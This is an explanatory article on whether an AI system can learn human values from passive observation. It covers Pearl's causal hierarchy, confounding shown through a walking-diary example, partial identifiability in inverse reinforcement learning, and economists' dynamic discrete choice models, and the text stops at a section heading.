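# Can human values be learned from passive observation without intervening?

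## What it means to learn values by watching

Value learning is the branch of AI research that tries to have systems learn what people want, instead of having a programmer specify it in advance. The system usually learns from records of what people bought, what they clicked on, where they drove, and what they wrote. Learning from these records doesn't affect the people in them. This makes the method inexpensive, and it appeals to those who don't want a system with unproven goals to act on people before it has learned what they care about. How much a system can learn this way is largely a question of cause and effect. Causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies such questions, has exact results on which facts can be established from a record.

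*Causality in the human niche* (Lange, 2025) defines *observational data* as data collected passively, without intervening or manipulating anything, such as a step counter's log of a person's walks. An *intervention*, written do(X = x), sets a variable from outside instead of letting it take its usual value. For example, a researcher intervenes by tossing a coin each morning and sending the person out for a walk on heads. A *counterfactual* is a statement about what would have happened to the same person had something been different, for example, that last Tuesday, which went badly, would have gone well with a walk.

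A quantity is *identifiable* if unlimited data of a given kind, together with stated assumptions, fix it to a single value. It is *partially identified* if they only narrow it to a range. Both terms set aside the problem of small samples, because the concern here is what would remain unknown however many records we had.

### Predicting people and recovering what they value

The usual formal representation of a person's values is a *reward function*, which gives each event a number for how much she values it. She acts in an *environment*, which consists of the states she can be in, the actions open to her, and the probabilities that those actions lead to new states. A *policy* is a rule for what she does, or with what probability, in each state. People also care about when rewards arrive, which is represented by a *discount rate* γ between 0 and 1. A reward t steps away counts γᵗ times as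 much as the same reward now, so at γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps away is worth about 0.35 times as much as an immediate one. *Inverse reinforcement learning* starts from a policy, or from recorded behaviour, and infers the reward function behind it.

Predicting someone's behaviour is easier than learning her values, but success at the first can look like success at the second. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where an observer can do the easier task but not the harder one. The learner is still discovering what she likes, as a film viewer does when trying out genres. The only assumption about her is that her average shortfall against the best fixed choice shrinks to zero over time. The observer sees her choices but not her enjoyment. If the observer only wants to pick what is best for her, it is enough to act as if she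 values only whatever she chose last. The observer's total loss then exceeds hers by at most 1. If the observer wants to learn the reward numbers, no method works in general, because for every method there is some learner of this kind on whom its error keeps growing in proportion to time. The observer can learn from her choices which option she likes best, but not necessarily by how much or how she ranks the others.

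Abdel Sadek and colleagues also found that a stronger assumption lets the observer recover the numerical values of her options. Suppose her probability of choosing an option rises exponentially with her estimate of its value, at a rate the observer knows, and her estimates converge on the true values. Once the observer fixes the sum of the values, the observer can calculate them from how often she chooses each option. The extra information comes from the assumption about how she chooses, since the record of her choices is the same kind as before.

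*Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's Research Agenda v0.9*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, argues that training a model of humans to predict well is not a way to locate values inside it. Values belong to one narrow level of description, more abstract than biology and less abstract than population statistics, and scoring a model only on prediction rewards it for describing people at a lower level. Such a model might predict everything a person does without any part of it corresponding to what she wants.

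If nothing ever changed, a system that predicted someone's behaviour perfectly would not need to learn her values. But a system that acts on her behalf puts her in situations that her past behaviour did not produce, and predicting what happens then is a different kind of problem from predicting what she will do next if left alone.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted such questions into three levels in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) and in a short note, *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy*. *Seeing* covers associations, such as whether customers who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss. *Doing* covers the effects of actions, such as what happens to sales if the shop doubles the price. Past sales data cannot in general answer that, because customers may respond differently than they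 did when prices changed for the usual reasons. *Imagining* covers counterfactuals, such as whether it was the aspirin that stopped my headache. Even an experiment cannot fully answer this, because nobody can rerun the same afternoon without the aspirin.

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, give all three levels an exact meaning with one device, the *structural causal model*. It consists of background factors U, with a probability P(u) for each of their possible settings, and one function for each recorded variable, which computes that variable from the background factors and other recorded variables. The levels are three ways to run it:

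- For seeing, run the functions as they stand and add up P(u) over the settings that produce the result of interest.
- For doing, replace the function for X with a constant x, run everything else unchanged, and add up again. This gives P(Y = y | do(X = x)).
- For imagining, run the original functions and the altered ones side by side on the same u, so that both results belong to the same individual.

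Observed outcomes can suggest the opposite of what an intervention would do. In an example from the same chapter, 74% of patients who take a drug survive, compared with 32% of those who do not. Yet if a health official gave the drug to everyone, 25% would survive, compared with 40% if no one received it. The figures differ because doctors prescribe the drug mainly to patients with a certain symptom, who happen to have a natural resistance to the disease. Someone with the full model could compute all four figures, but someone with only the hospital's records would have just the first two.

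### One diary, two worlds

The same thing happens with records of ordinary life. Suppose a woman records in her diary each day whether she went for a walk (X = 1 if she did) and whether the day was good (Y = 1 if it was). Over the years, she walked on half the days, half the days were good, and the two entries agreed 80% of the time. An assistant reads the diary to find out whether walks do her good.

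In one possible world, the walks do make her days better. She chooses whether to walk as if by tossing a coin, and her day is good with probability 0.8 if she walks and 0.2 if she doesn't. The probability of a good day if someone made her walk, P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)), is then also 0.8.

In another possible world, walks have no effect, and only free time changes how likely a day is to be good. Half of her days are free. She walks on 90% of free days and 10% of busy ones. Free days are good with probability 0.875 and busy days with probability 0.125, whether or not she walks. Making her walk on a randomly chosen day doesn't change whether she is free, so P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = ½ × 0.875 + ½ × 0.125 = 0.5.

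| | Walks cause good days | Free time causes both |
|---|---|---|
| Days with a walk that were good | 40% | 40% |
| Days with a walk that were bad | 10% | 10% |
| Days without a walk that were good | 10% | 10% |
| Days without a walk that were bad | 40% | 40% |
| Good days if someone sends her walking every day | 80% | 50% |
| Good days if someone keeps her at home every day | 20% | 50% |

The first four rows cover everything the diary can record, and they match exactly. Free time is a *confounder*, an unrecorded common cause of two recorded variables. If the diary recorded it, the assistant could compare free days with a walk to free days without one, and in the free-time world it would find no difference.

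The diary does put limits on how often days would be good if she were made to walk. On days when she walked anyway, an order to walk would have changed nothing, as Bareinboim and colleagues observe about patients who take a treatment of their own accord. Good days with a walk make up 0.4 of all days, so P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) is at least 0.4. Days without a walk make up another 0.5, and any number of them, from none to all, could have been good with a walk. The answer therefore lies between 0.4 and 0.9. This is called partial identification, and more years of diary would not narrow the range. The same reasoning puts P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0)) between 0.1 and 0.6, so the effect of walking lies between −0.2 and +0.8 and could be negative or positive.

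Adding a column for free time would not fill every gap, either. If she has never gone swimming, the diary can't show what swimming would do for her, however many columns it has. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) contains a theorem that covers both failures. Two environments can produce identical records and still differ in what an action would do if that action never occurs in the records. Even when every action occurs, the environments can differ because the records omit something that influenced both the choice and the outcome.

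### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues proved that the diary is the normal case. They say that one level *collapses* to a lower level, for a given true model, if every model that agrees with the true model at the lower level also agrees with it at the higher one. If doing collapsed to seeing, an observer could fit any model to the record, intervene in that model, and trust the answer. Their *causal hierarchy theorem* is that collapse almost never happens. The models in which it does form a set of measure zero, so a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has probability zero of being among them.

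The result is stronger between seeing and doing because it has no exceptions. For any model, there is another with the same observational probabilities but different effects of interventions. The proof shows how to construct this second model. If the recorded variables depend on one another, the second model has none of them affect any other, and a single hidden factor drives them all, tuned to reproduce the same record, as in the free-time world. If the variables do not depend on one another, the second model adds a dependence that the record does not show. In the chapter's example, treatment and recovery look like two unrelated coin tosses, and in one model that fits the record, they are unrelated. In another model that fits equally well, giving everyone the treatment raises recovery from 1/2 to 3/4.

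A larger neural network trained on more observational data does not solve this problem, even though neural networks can approximate practically any function. *The Causal-Neural Connection* (Xia, Lee and colleagues, 2021) shows that for every structural causal model, there is a network-based model that matches it at all three levels. It also shows that training on observational data is not enough to find that model, because such training selects only for a match at the level of seeing, and many networks that match at that level make different predictions about interventions.

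Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading their theorem as ruling out causal inference from records, and much of their field consists of assumptions that make it possible. One popular kind of assumption is a diagram of which variables affect which. Given such a diagram, the algorithms in *Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy* (Shpitser and Pearl, 2008) determine whether a given effect follows from observational data and, if so, compute it. For the woman's diary, the diagram would have to state whether anything unrecorded affects both her walks and her good days, which is the question in dispute.

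*A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) proves that no statistical test could verify an assumption strong enough to justify the step from doing to imagining in general, even if the time order of the variables is known. The assumptions therefore have to come from somewhere else, such as knowledge of how the system works. They can be powerful when they are right. For example, if there are no hidden common causes, all relationships are linear, and the noise is not Gaussian (bell-shaped), then observational data alone determine the whole causal model.

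### Why more data does not help

Suppose the assistant has to decide whether to urge the woman to walk more. Each walk takes an hour of her time. If walks cause good days, the assistant should urge her to walk, but if free time causes both the walks and the good days, it should leave her alone. How well can any decision rule do?

*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) gives the argument for personal archives in general. Suppose two worlds produce records with the same probabilities, but the right action is a₀ in one and a₁ in the other. A rule that chooses an action from the record, perhaps with some randomness, then has the same output distribution, Q, in both worlds. It is right with probability Q(a₀) in one world and Q(a₁) in the other. These sum to at most 1, so at least one is at most 1/2. The rule therefore errs at least half the time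 in at least one world, however long the record is. Always urging a walk is always right in one world and always wrong in the other, while choosing by a fair coin toss errs exactly half the time in both.

Ordinary statistical uncertainty, by contrast, shrinks with more data. If the probabilities of the same events differ even slightly between two worlds, evidence accumulates over independent observations, and the error of the best rule for telling the worlds apart falls towards zero. Learning which world is the real one is impossible only when the probabilities are exactly the same.

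*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) extends the bound from one decision to a range of possible interventions. A learner's error is the share of interventions whose outcome it gets wrong. In the worst case, this error is at least half the largest disagreement between any two models that fit the data. The only feature of the data that affects this minimum is which situations occur in it. Testing on new data of the same kind will not expose the problem. In the paper's experiment, networks trained on 60,000 images of digits whose ink colour tracked their size made no errors on held-out images. When the researchers edited individual digits, the networks' answers conflicted with the digits' shapes in 26% of cases, as often as answers based on colour alone would.

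Value learning has its own version of the two worlds. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) models a user who repeatedly chooses among options that succeed or fail. A biased user perceives a success as a success with probability u and a failure as a success with probability v. If an option truly succeeds with probability μ, she experiences it as succeeding with probability uμ + v(1 − μ). An unbiased user with the same starting beliefs and the same way of choosing, in a world where that is the true success rate, makes the same choices with the same probabilities, however long the observation lasts. No method that sees only actions can therefore do better than guessing which user it is observing. The proof covers a bias that stays fixed. The paper leaves open whether observation could detect confirmation bias, where the distortion depends on what the user already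 believes.

Alpay and Alpay note that the tie between the worlds can be broken by a reliable statement from the person, an intervention, or a good reason to exclude one of the worlds. A preference for simple explanations is sometimes offered as such a reason, but it can lead to the wrong choice. In the diary example, it favors the world without a hidden variable, so the woman would be advised to walk more even if her walks do nothing.

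### Smiling and Utopamine

A 2016 LessWrong post applied this problem to value learning, using an invented brain chemical called "Utopamine". Suppose a person's happiness is a linear function of how much Utopamine her brain contains, and she smiles only when the concentration is above 3 parts per million. A system that sees her Utopamine level and her face, and tries to predict how happy she says she is, will notice that smiles go with happiness and wrongly conclude that smiling is partly responsible. The post presented this as a practical problem because people want value learners to watch for safety reasons, and if watching is not enough, someone has to make interventions safe too.

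The example does not quite work as it stands. If happiness is an exact linear function of Utopamine and the system observes the Utopamine level, smiles don't improve the prediction, so a sensible regression would give them no weight. If the system can't observe the Utopamine level, the example is equivalent to the walk diary.

The commenters complained instead that the post overclaimed, since observational data can sometimes separate correlation from causation. One of them supposed that each variable has its own independent source of noise. If Utopamine causes both smiling and reported happiness, then smiling and happiness are unrelated among moments with the same Utopamine level, but Utopamine and happiness are still related among moments with the same amount of smiling. That pattern rules out many causal structures. The commenter thought it would leave two, and that a time lag might decide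 between them.

*Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026) explains that three causal structures fit any three variables with this pattern. Utopamine may cause both smiling and happiness, smiling may raise Utopamine, which raises happiness, or happiness may raise Utopamine, which causes smiling. The pattern rules out smiling and happiness independently affecting Utopamine, because they would then be unrelated overall. Making the person smile would make her happier only in the second of the three structures. Time order helps a great deal in telling them apart. If Utopamine rises first, only the structure where it causes both is left.

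So the reply is right if certain conditions hold. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026) lists four. The first, the causal Markov condition, is that each variable is independent of everything it does not affect once its direct causes are known. The second, faithfulness, is that the only independences in the data are those the causal structure forces. The other two are that there are no unrecorded common causes and that the statistical tests give correct results. *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026) adds that there must be no causal cycles, and notes that even with all of these conditions and infinite data, many standard methods recover only a group of structures like the three above.

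The commenter's argument depends most on the condition about common causes. Suppose that sleeping well raises both Utopamine and happiness, and that Utopamine makes people smile but has no effect on happiness. Among moments with equal Utopamine, smiling and happiness are again unrelated. Among moments with equal smiling, Utopamine and happiness are again related, and Utopamine can still rise first. Every clue in the commenter's argument is present, but a system that relied on them would give people Utopamine without making them happier. Ruling out such common causes is a strong assumption for records of human life, because sleep, health, money and mood affect nearly everything and mostly go unrecorded.

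Faithfulness is also a strange condition to rely on. In *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards*, Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald (2026) grant that it holds for almost all parameter values in many standard families of models, but note that no test can confirm it and that it fails naturally where relationships are mechanistic. One such case is the post's original noise-free example, where happiness and Utopamine are the same quantity on two scales. Once either is known, the other adds no information about smiling, so the data cannot show which of them produces the smile. The commenter's independent noise removes this difficulty.

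Another commenter objected that the example was about a causal relationship and had nothing to do with values. The objection has some merit. A system could learn every effect of Utopamine, or of walks, without learning whether the person wants to be happy or how much of her time she would give up for it. To learn that, it has to observe what she chooses when she knows what the results will be.

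## What a perfect chooser's behaviour reveals about their reward function

Suppose the assistant gets to observe exactly that. Each day a woman either walks or rests. Walking makes her fit the next day, and resting makes her unfit. She knows this and makes no mistakes. The assistant knows her full policy and her *planner*, the process that turns her reward function into a policy, although nobody really knows the planner of an actual person. How much of her reward function can the assistant work out?

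### Ng and Russell's condition

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces this question to Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether observing an optimal controller reveals the costs it minimises. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave the standard answer for AI by describing every reward function that makes a given policy optimal.

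Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, state the condition as follows. Let R list the reward for each state. Let P be the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under her policy, and Pₐ the same table if she takes action a instead. With discount rate γ and the identity matrix I, her policy is optimal if and only if, for every action a,

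(P − Pₐ)(I − γP)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

The term (I − γP)⁻¹R equals R + γPR + γ²P²R + …, which is the total discounted reward she can expect from each state if she follows her policy. Multiplying it by P averages these totals over the states she may be in tomorrow if she follows her policy today. Multiplying it by Pₐ gives the corresponding average if she takes action a today and returns to her policy afterwards. The condition therefore requires that no one-day departure from her policy makes her better off.

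Suppose the woman walks every day. The only possible departure is to rest for a day, and the algebra reduces to R(fit) ≥ R(unfit). Rewards of 1 and 0 satisfy this, as do 1,000 and 0, 5 and 4.999, and 0 and 0. The all-zero reward function, which describes someone who cares about nothing, fits every policy in every environment, because any table multiplied by a list of zeros gives zeros, so no change in behaviour would earn her more reward.

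The assistant could insist that walking be strictly better than resting, which excludes the zeros. But rewards arbitrarily close to zero still pass, as one reader observes in notes on *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Ng and Russell choose the reward function that separates the observed policy most sharply from the alternatives. This gives a definite answer, but nothing in her behaviour supports the algorithm's preference for sharp separation.

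Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Amin and Singh prove that adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying every reward by a positive number, leaves the best policies unchanged in every environment. For example, if four states have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4, subtracting 1 from each and dividing by 3 gives the equivalent rewards 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1. The assistant should worry about reward functions that agree on what she should do now but disagree on what she should do in another environment.

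### When the ambiguity matters

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) gives a way to check whether a kind of data is good enough for a given purpose. It treats a data source as a function f, which takes a reward function R and returns the data R would produce in unlimited supply. An observer of the data cannot tell apart reward functions with the same f(R). The purpose is another function g, which returns whatever the assistant wants to compute from R. The data are sufficient if f(R₁) = f(R₂) always implies g(R₁) = g(R₂), meaning that reward functions that produce the same data also give the same result.

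If the assistant only has to plan the woman's days in her present environment, it can use any reward function that ranks fit above unfit. To predict whether she would give up a holiday worth 50 to stay fit, it also needs to know how much more she values being fit. She would give up the holiday if fit is worth 1,000 and unfit 0, but not if fit is worth 1 and unfit 0, and the record of her behaviour is consistent with both.

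A person's *Q-function* gives, for each state and action, the total discounted reward she can expect if she takes that action and then follows her policy. Her optimal policy depends on her reward function only through her optimal Q-function. Two reward functions that give her the same optimal Q-function therefore give her the same optimal policy, so her behaviour cannot reveal more about her reward function than her Q-function would.

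### Three changes that behaviour can hide

Skalse and colleagues let the reward R(s, a, s′) depend on the chooser's current state s, her action a and the next state s′. They then ask which changes to R leave each kind of data unchanged.

*Potential shaping* gives each state a number Φ(s), its potential, and changes the reward to

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Suppose that γ is 0.9 and that the woman gets 2 from each walk and nothing from being fit. Give the fit state a potential of −10 and the unfit state a potential of 0. Her reward then falls by 0.9 × 10 = 9 on every day that leads to fitness and rises by 10 on every day that she begins fit. A walk, which always leads to fitness, is now worth 2 − 9 = −7, and being fit is worth 10. The gain comes a day after the loss, so it is discounted to 9 and cancels the loss. A woman who enjoys walks and doesn't care about fitness therefore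 behaves exactly like a woman who hates walks and puts up with them to be fit. The same cancellation happens over any sequence of states, leaving only −Φ for her starting state, which she can't change.

*Redistribution over next states* changes the rewards for the possible outcomes of an action but keeps their average. If τ(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to s′, the requirement is

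Σ τ(s′ | s, a) R₂(s, a, s′) = Σ τ(s′ | s, a) R₁(s, a, s′),

with both sums running over s′. Someone who chooses by average reward will not act differently.

*Masking* lets the rewards for a set 𝒳 of events take any values, as long as R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) for every event outside 𝒳. If the woman can never get to water, for example, the reward for swimming can be anything.

### What each kind of data settles

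| Unlimited data of this kind | What remains open about the reward function |
|---|---|
| An optimal policy | Any change that keeps the same actions best in every state |
| A noisily rational (Boltzmann) policy | Potential shaping and redistribution over next states |
| Noisy comparisons of stretches of behaviour of any length | Only the rewards for impossible events |
| Noisy comparisons of whole courses of events from a starting state | Potential shaping with equal potentials for all starting states, and the rewards for unreachable events |
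| Noiseless comparisons of stretches of behaviour | At least the scale and the rewards for impossible events; in some environments, everything except the order of the rewards and which are zero |

An optimal policy shows which actions are best but not how much better they are. In Skalse and colleagues' formulation, a changed reward function R₂ fits the policy if each state s can be given a new total value Ψ(s) such that the average of R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′) equals Ψ(s) for her best actions and is less than Ψ(s) for all others. The gap can be any size, so walking could beat resting by 2 or by 2,000. The result assumes that she takes each of the actions tied for best at least sometimes, so the observer can count any action she never takes as worse. Without that assumption, the all-zero reward function would fit again.

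A *Boltzmann-rational* person sometimes takes inferior actions, but less often the worse they are. Her policy is

π(a | s) = exp(βA(s, a)) / Σ exp(βA(s, b)),

where the sum runs over all actions b. A(s, a) measures how far the total reward after a falls short of the total after the best action, and β sets how strongly such differences affect her. If β = 1 and walking beats resting by 2, she walks on about 88% of days. An observer who knows β can run the calculation backwards and recover the 2 from the 88%. Her occasional rests therefore supply information that a perfectly regular walker would not give. They still don't separate the woman who enjoys walks from the woman who hates them, since both walk on 88% of days.

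Cao and colleagues give an explicit formula for a closely related planner, who maximises reward plus a bonus for keeping her choices varied. If λ is the weight on the bonus, the reward functions that fit her policy are exactly

f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ τ(s′ | s, a) v(s′),

with one freely chosen number v(s) for each state. Whatever numbers the observer picks, the formula gives a reward function under which the observed policy is best and v(s) is the total value of being in state s. Counting gives the same result. With n states and k actions there are nk unknown rewards, but the choice probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers. The observer is n numbers short. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions, where the open part is again potential shaping, together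 with changes to events that have probability zero.

Cao and colleagues also note that many popular methods in effect set v to a constant, which assumes the person ignores the future. Someone using such a method on the 88% walker would conclude that she enjoys walks, whichever woman she is.

Comparisons can distinguish the two women, but they are not quite passive data, because somebody has to show a person the pairs. Let G be the total discounted reward over a stretch of behaviour. A Boltzmann-noisy judge prefers stretch 2 to stretch 1 with probability exp(βG₂) / (exp(βG₁) + exp(βG₂)). If she picks a single event over nothing at all with probability p, the reward for the event is (1/β) log(p/(1 − p)). With β = 1, the woman who enjoys walks picks a single walk over nothing 88% of the time, and the woman who hates them picks it 0.1% of the time. This works only because each woman can judge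 a walk apart from its aftermath. If both start out unfit and compare only whole courses of events, they become indistinguishable again.

A judge who makes mistakes can reveal more than one who doesn't. A noiseless judge always picks £100 over nothing and £40 over nothing, so her answers give only an order. That order can't show whether she would take a sure £40 over an even chance of £100. A Boltzmann-noisy judge makes fewer mistakes about the £100 than about the £40, and the difference in error rates shows how much more she values it. Skalse and colleagues stress that this depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on seeing each comparison many times. If she instead slipped on 5% of answers whatever the stakes, her error rates would not show how much she values each sum. A noiseless judge can also reveal how much she values things if she chooses between lotteries over courses of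 events. Her choices then determine the total reward of each course, except for scale and a constant.

Most of this ambiguity is harmless as long as the environment stays the same. Skalse and colleagues find that optimal policies, Boltzmann policies and noisy comparisons all contain enough information to compute a best policy for the environment the data came from. Noiseless comparisons are the exception, because when actions have uncertain results, the order of the outcomes may not determine which action is best.

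### A ticket at new odds

Suppose a woman can spend her money on a magazine, worth 2 to her, or on a scratch card that wins with probability 0.1. If a win is worth 10 to her and a loss 0, the card is worth 1 on average. If she only likes scratching, so that a win and a loss are both worth 1, the card is again worth 1. Her behaviour is the same in both cases. If she is a perfect chooser, she always buys the magazine, and if she is Boltzmann-rational, she buys the card with the same probability in each case.

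Now the shop starts selling cards that win half the time. Each card is worth 5 to the woman who wants to win and still 1 to the woman who likes scratching. An assistant that had learned the wrong reward function would keep buying magazines for the woman who wants to win, and she would get 3 less value each time.

The possible error is also much larger than these two cases suggest. For any number L, a win worth 2.25L − 1.25 and a loss worth 1.25 − 0.25L average 1 at the old odds and L at the new ones. If L = −100, the woman dreads winning, at −226.25, and enjoys losing, at 26.25, but she would still have bought the same magazines.

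Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens for any true reward function R₁, old transition probabilities τ₁ and new ones τ₂. For any choice of numbers L(s, a), one for each state and action, there is a reward function R₂ that has the same average reward as R₁ for every action under τ₁, and whose average under τ₂ is L(s, a) wherever the two sets of probabilities differ. The proof repeats the ticket calculation for each affected state and action. The rewards must satisfy two linear equations, one for the old probabilities and one for the new, and a solution always exists because two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other. Since redistribution leaves the Q-function unchanged, the theorem covers any data that depends on the rewards only through the Q-function, including optimal and Boltzmann policies.

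The theorem puts no limit on the size of rewards, so the problem may be less serious in practice than the theorem implies. If the chance of winning rises only from 0.1 to 0.11, a scratch card's value can rise from 1 to 5 only if a win is worth 361 and a loss −39. An assistant with good reason to believe that no scratch card has stakes that large can treat a small change in the odds as a small problem.

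It also relies on rewards that refer to the next state, as Skalse and colleagues point out. If the reward depends only on the current state and the action, there is nothing to redistribute, and the Q-function determines the reward function completely. For the scratch card, this means assuming that buying it is worth the same whether it wins or loses, which is true only of the woman who likes scratching. A modeller could instead make "has won" and "has lost" separate states with their own rewards. But the assistant would then need data that distinguish the values of those states, and purchases at fixed odds don't provide any.

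### The same problem in economics

Economists have long studied the case where payoffs depend only on the current state and action, and they find that predictions can fail there too. In a *dynamic discrete choice* model, a person repeatedly picks one option while taking the future into account. She also responds to passing influences that the economist can't see, such as a sore foot. These play the same role as noise in a Boltzmann policy. Under a common assumption about their distribution, the difference between the log probabilities of choosing two options equals the difference between the options' total values.

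A well-known case is Rust's 1987 study of when to replace a bus engine. Replacement is expensive, but an old engine costs more to run. The mileages at which engines get replaced don't determine these costs, so Rust obtained them by assuming that replacement costs the same at any mileage and that running a new engine costs nothing. In 1994 he proved that choice data do not determine the discount rate either, unless the economist adds restrictions.

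Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, worked out exactly how much an economist must assume to infer payoffs from choices. If the economist fixes the discount rate, the distribution of the unseen influences, and the present and future payoffs of one reference option, then exactly one set of payoffs for the other options fits the data. Different assumptions would fit the same data equally well but give different payoffs. Magnac and Thesmar cite Manski's observation, which follows from this, that for any person who plans ahead, there is a person who cares only about the present and makes the same choices.

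In the example of the two walkers, suppose an assistant uses resting as the reference option. If it sets the payoff from resting to 0 in both states, it will conclude that the woman enjoys walks. If it sets the payoff to 10 when she is fit and 0 when she isn't, it will conclude that she hates walks and wants to be fit. Setting the reference payoff to zero therefore affects whether the assistant concludes that she values the walk or what it leads to, even though it looks like a bookkeeping convention.

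One way to learn the discount rate is to find something that changes a person's future without changing her payoffs today. If her choices respond to it, she must care about the future. But Abbring and Daljord (2020) show that several discount rates can still fit her choices. Using the wrong rate also causes errors. In the walking example, the −9 and the +10 cancel when γ is 0.9 but add up to −4 when it is 0.5. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that such errors are possible in all but trivial environments. If potential shaping leaves the data unchanged, one can add a term of any size to the reward function that has no effect on the data at the true discount rate but matters at another rate.

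Some predictions are still correct. *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021) gives a test for whether all the payoffs that fit a record predict the same behaviour after a given change. With β = 1 and γ = 0.9, the two walkers illustrate the paper's main cases.

| Change | Days walked if she enjoys walks | Days walked if she hates walks but wants to be fit |
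|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 88% |
| Someone pays her a reward of 1 per walk | 95% | 95% |
| Each walk doubles in length, doubling what the walk itself gives her | 98% | under 1% |
| A pill keeps her fit whether or not she walks | 88% | under 1% |

The effect of the payment is predictable because a woman's choices show how much better off she would be if she always walked than if she always rested. This difference is 20 for both women, and a payment of 1 per walk adds 10 to it, whatever the other payoffs are. Doubling the length of the walk, however, multiplies a quantity that the record does not reveal, and the pill changes what resting leads to. Before the pill, walking and becoming fit always went together, so nobody could tell whether a woman disliked walking itself or becoming fit.

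According to Kalouptsidi and colleagues, behaviour is also predictable when an option is removed and nothing else changes. When an option is added, behaviour is predictable only if the new option's payoff is a suitable mixture of existing payoffs and its consequences are a matching mixture of existing consequences. Behaviour is usually unpredictable when one group's payoffs are replaced with another's, or when the cost of replacing bus engines changes by a percentage, which is one way to read the experiment Rust ran on his own model. Even when the economist can predict behaviour, they may not be able to tell whether people end up better off. If all payoffs doubled, for example, the economist could predict what people would do but not how much they would gain or lose.

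This can change the predicted effects of a policy. An earlier study modelled whether American landowners plant crops, and set some of the costs of switching land use to zero because little was known about them. Kalouptsidi and colleagues added data on the resale price of farmland, which they treated as a measure of the total value of owning land in a given state. These totals correspond to the free numbers v(s) in the formula of Cao and colleagues, so the prices provide the information missing from the choices. The new data were inconsistent with the zero costs. Both versions of the model gave the same prediction about how land use responds to a lasting change in crop returns. Their predictions differed, even in direction, for a rise in the cost of replanting, such as a fertiliser tax would cause.

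The resale prices were also passive data, so gaps in a record can sometimes be filled without an experiment. But the method required further assumptions about how land markets work, and most of what people care about has no resale price. Another way to get the missing numbers is to observe the same person in a sufficiently different environment. Assumptions about the form of the payoffs can also help. Kalouptsidi and colleagues show that, if correct, these assumptions make many of the predictions in applied economics possible.

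### Acting on a reward function that remains uncertain

An assistant may have to act before anyone knows which reward function is right. One option is to work out the range of possible results, as in the example of using a walking diary to estimate the effect of a walk. Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues do this in *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* for economic predictions where the data do not determine a single value.

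Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, apply a similar idea to reward learning. They object that the test of Skalse and colleagues is hard to carry out in all but simple cases and gives only a yes or a no. A kind of data fails the test if two reward functions in a group lead to even slightly different results. They also criticise the usual practice of picking an arbitrary reward function from those that fit and treating it as the truth.

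Their alternative begins with the *feasible set*, which contains every reward function that fits the data. For each option, the assistant computes the largest loss that any reward function in the set would imply, then chooses the option whose largest loss is smallest. Lazzati and Metelli call this remaining loss the *uninformativeness* of the data for the task. If it is small, the assistant can go ahead without knowing the true reward function. Otherwise, it needs more data or has to accept a weaker guarantee.

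Suppose that a win and a loss on the scratch card are each worth between 0 and 10. Given her old behaviour, a card with even odds of winning could then be worth between about 0.56 and 5, while the magazine is worth 2. Buying the card could leave her at most 1.44 worse off than buying the magazine, while buying the magazine could leave her 3 worse off, so an assistant that has to choose one or the other should buy the card. If it can choose at random with suitable probabilities, the largest expected loss falls to just under 1.

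Buying the card turns out worst if the woman would rather lose than win. Her old purchases are consistent with that preference, but it is implausible. If the assistant assumes that she values winning at least as much as losing, the largest possible loss from buying the card falls from 1.44 to 1. The method makes it easy to see how much such an assumption lowers the worst-case loss, but it can't protect the assistant from a mistaken one. The most important assumption is about her planner. If she doesn't choose as the assistant assumes, her true reward function may lie outside the feasible set, and the guarantee no longer applies.

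## Separating what people want from how they err

A woman plays chess online and usually loses. She may be trying to win but playing badly, or she may be losing on purpose, perhaps to please her opponents. An assistant that assumes she chooses perfectly will conclude that she wants to lose. If it allows for mistakes, it has to infer both her reward function (what she wants) and her planner (how she chooses moves to get it) from the same games.

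Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether this is possible. They assume that the observer already knows the player's full policy and her environment, so it can predict her move in every position and would learn nothing from watching more games. A planner p turns a reward function R into a policy p(R), and a pair (p, R) is *compatible* with her policy π if p(R) = π. The observer has to choose among the compatible pairs.

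### Any reward function fits any behaviour

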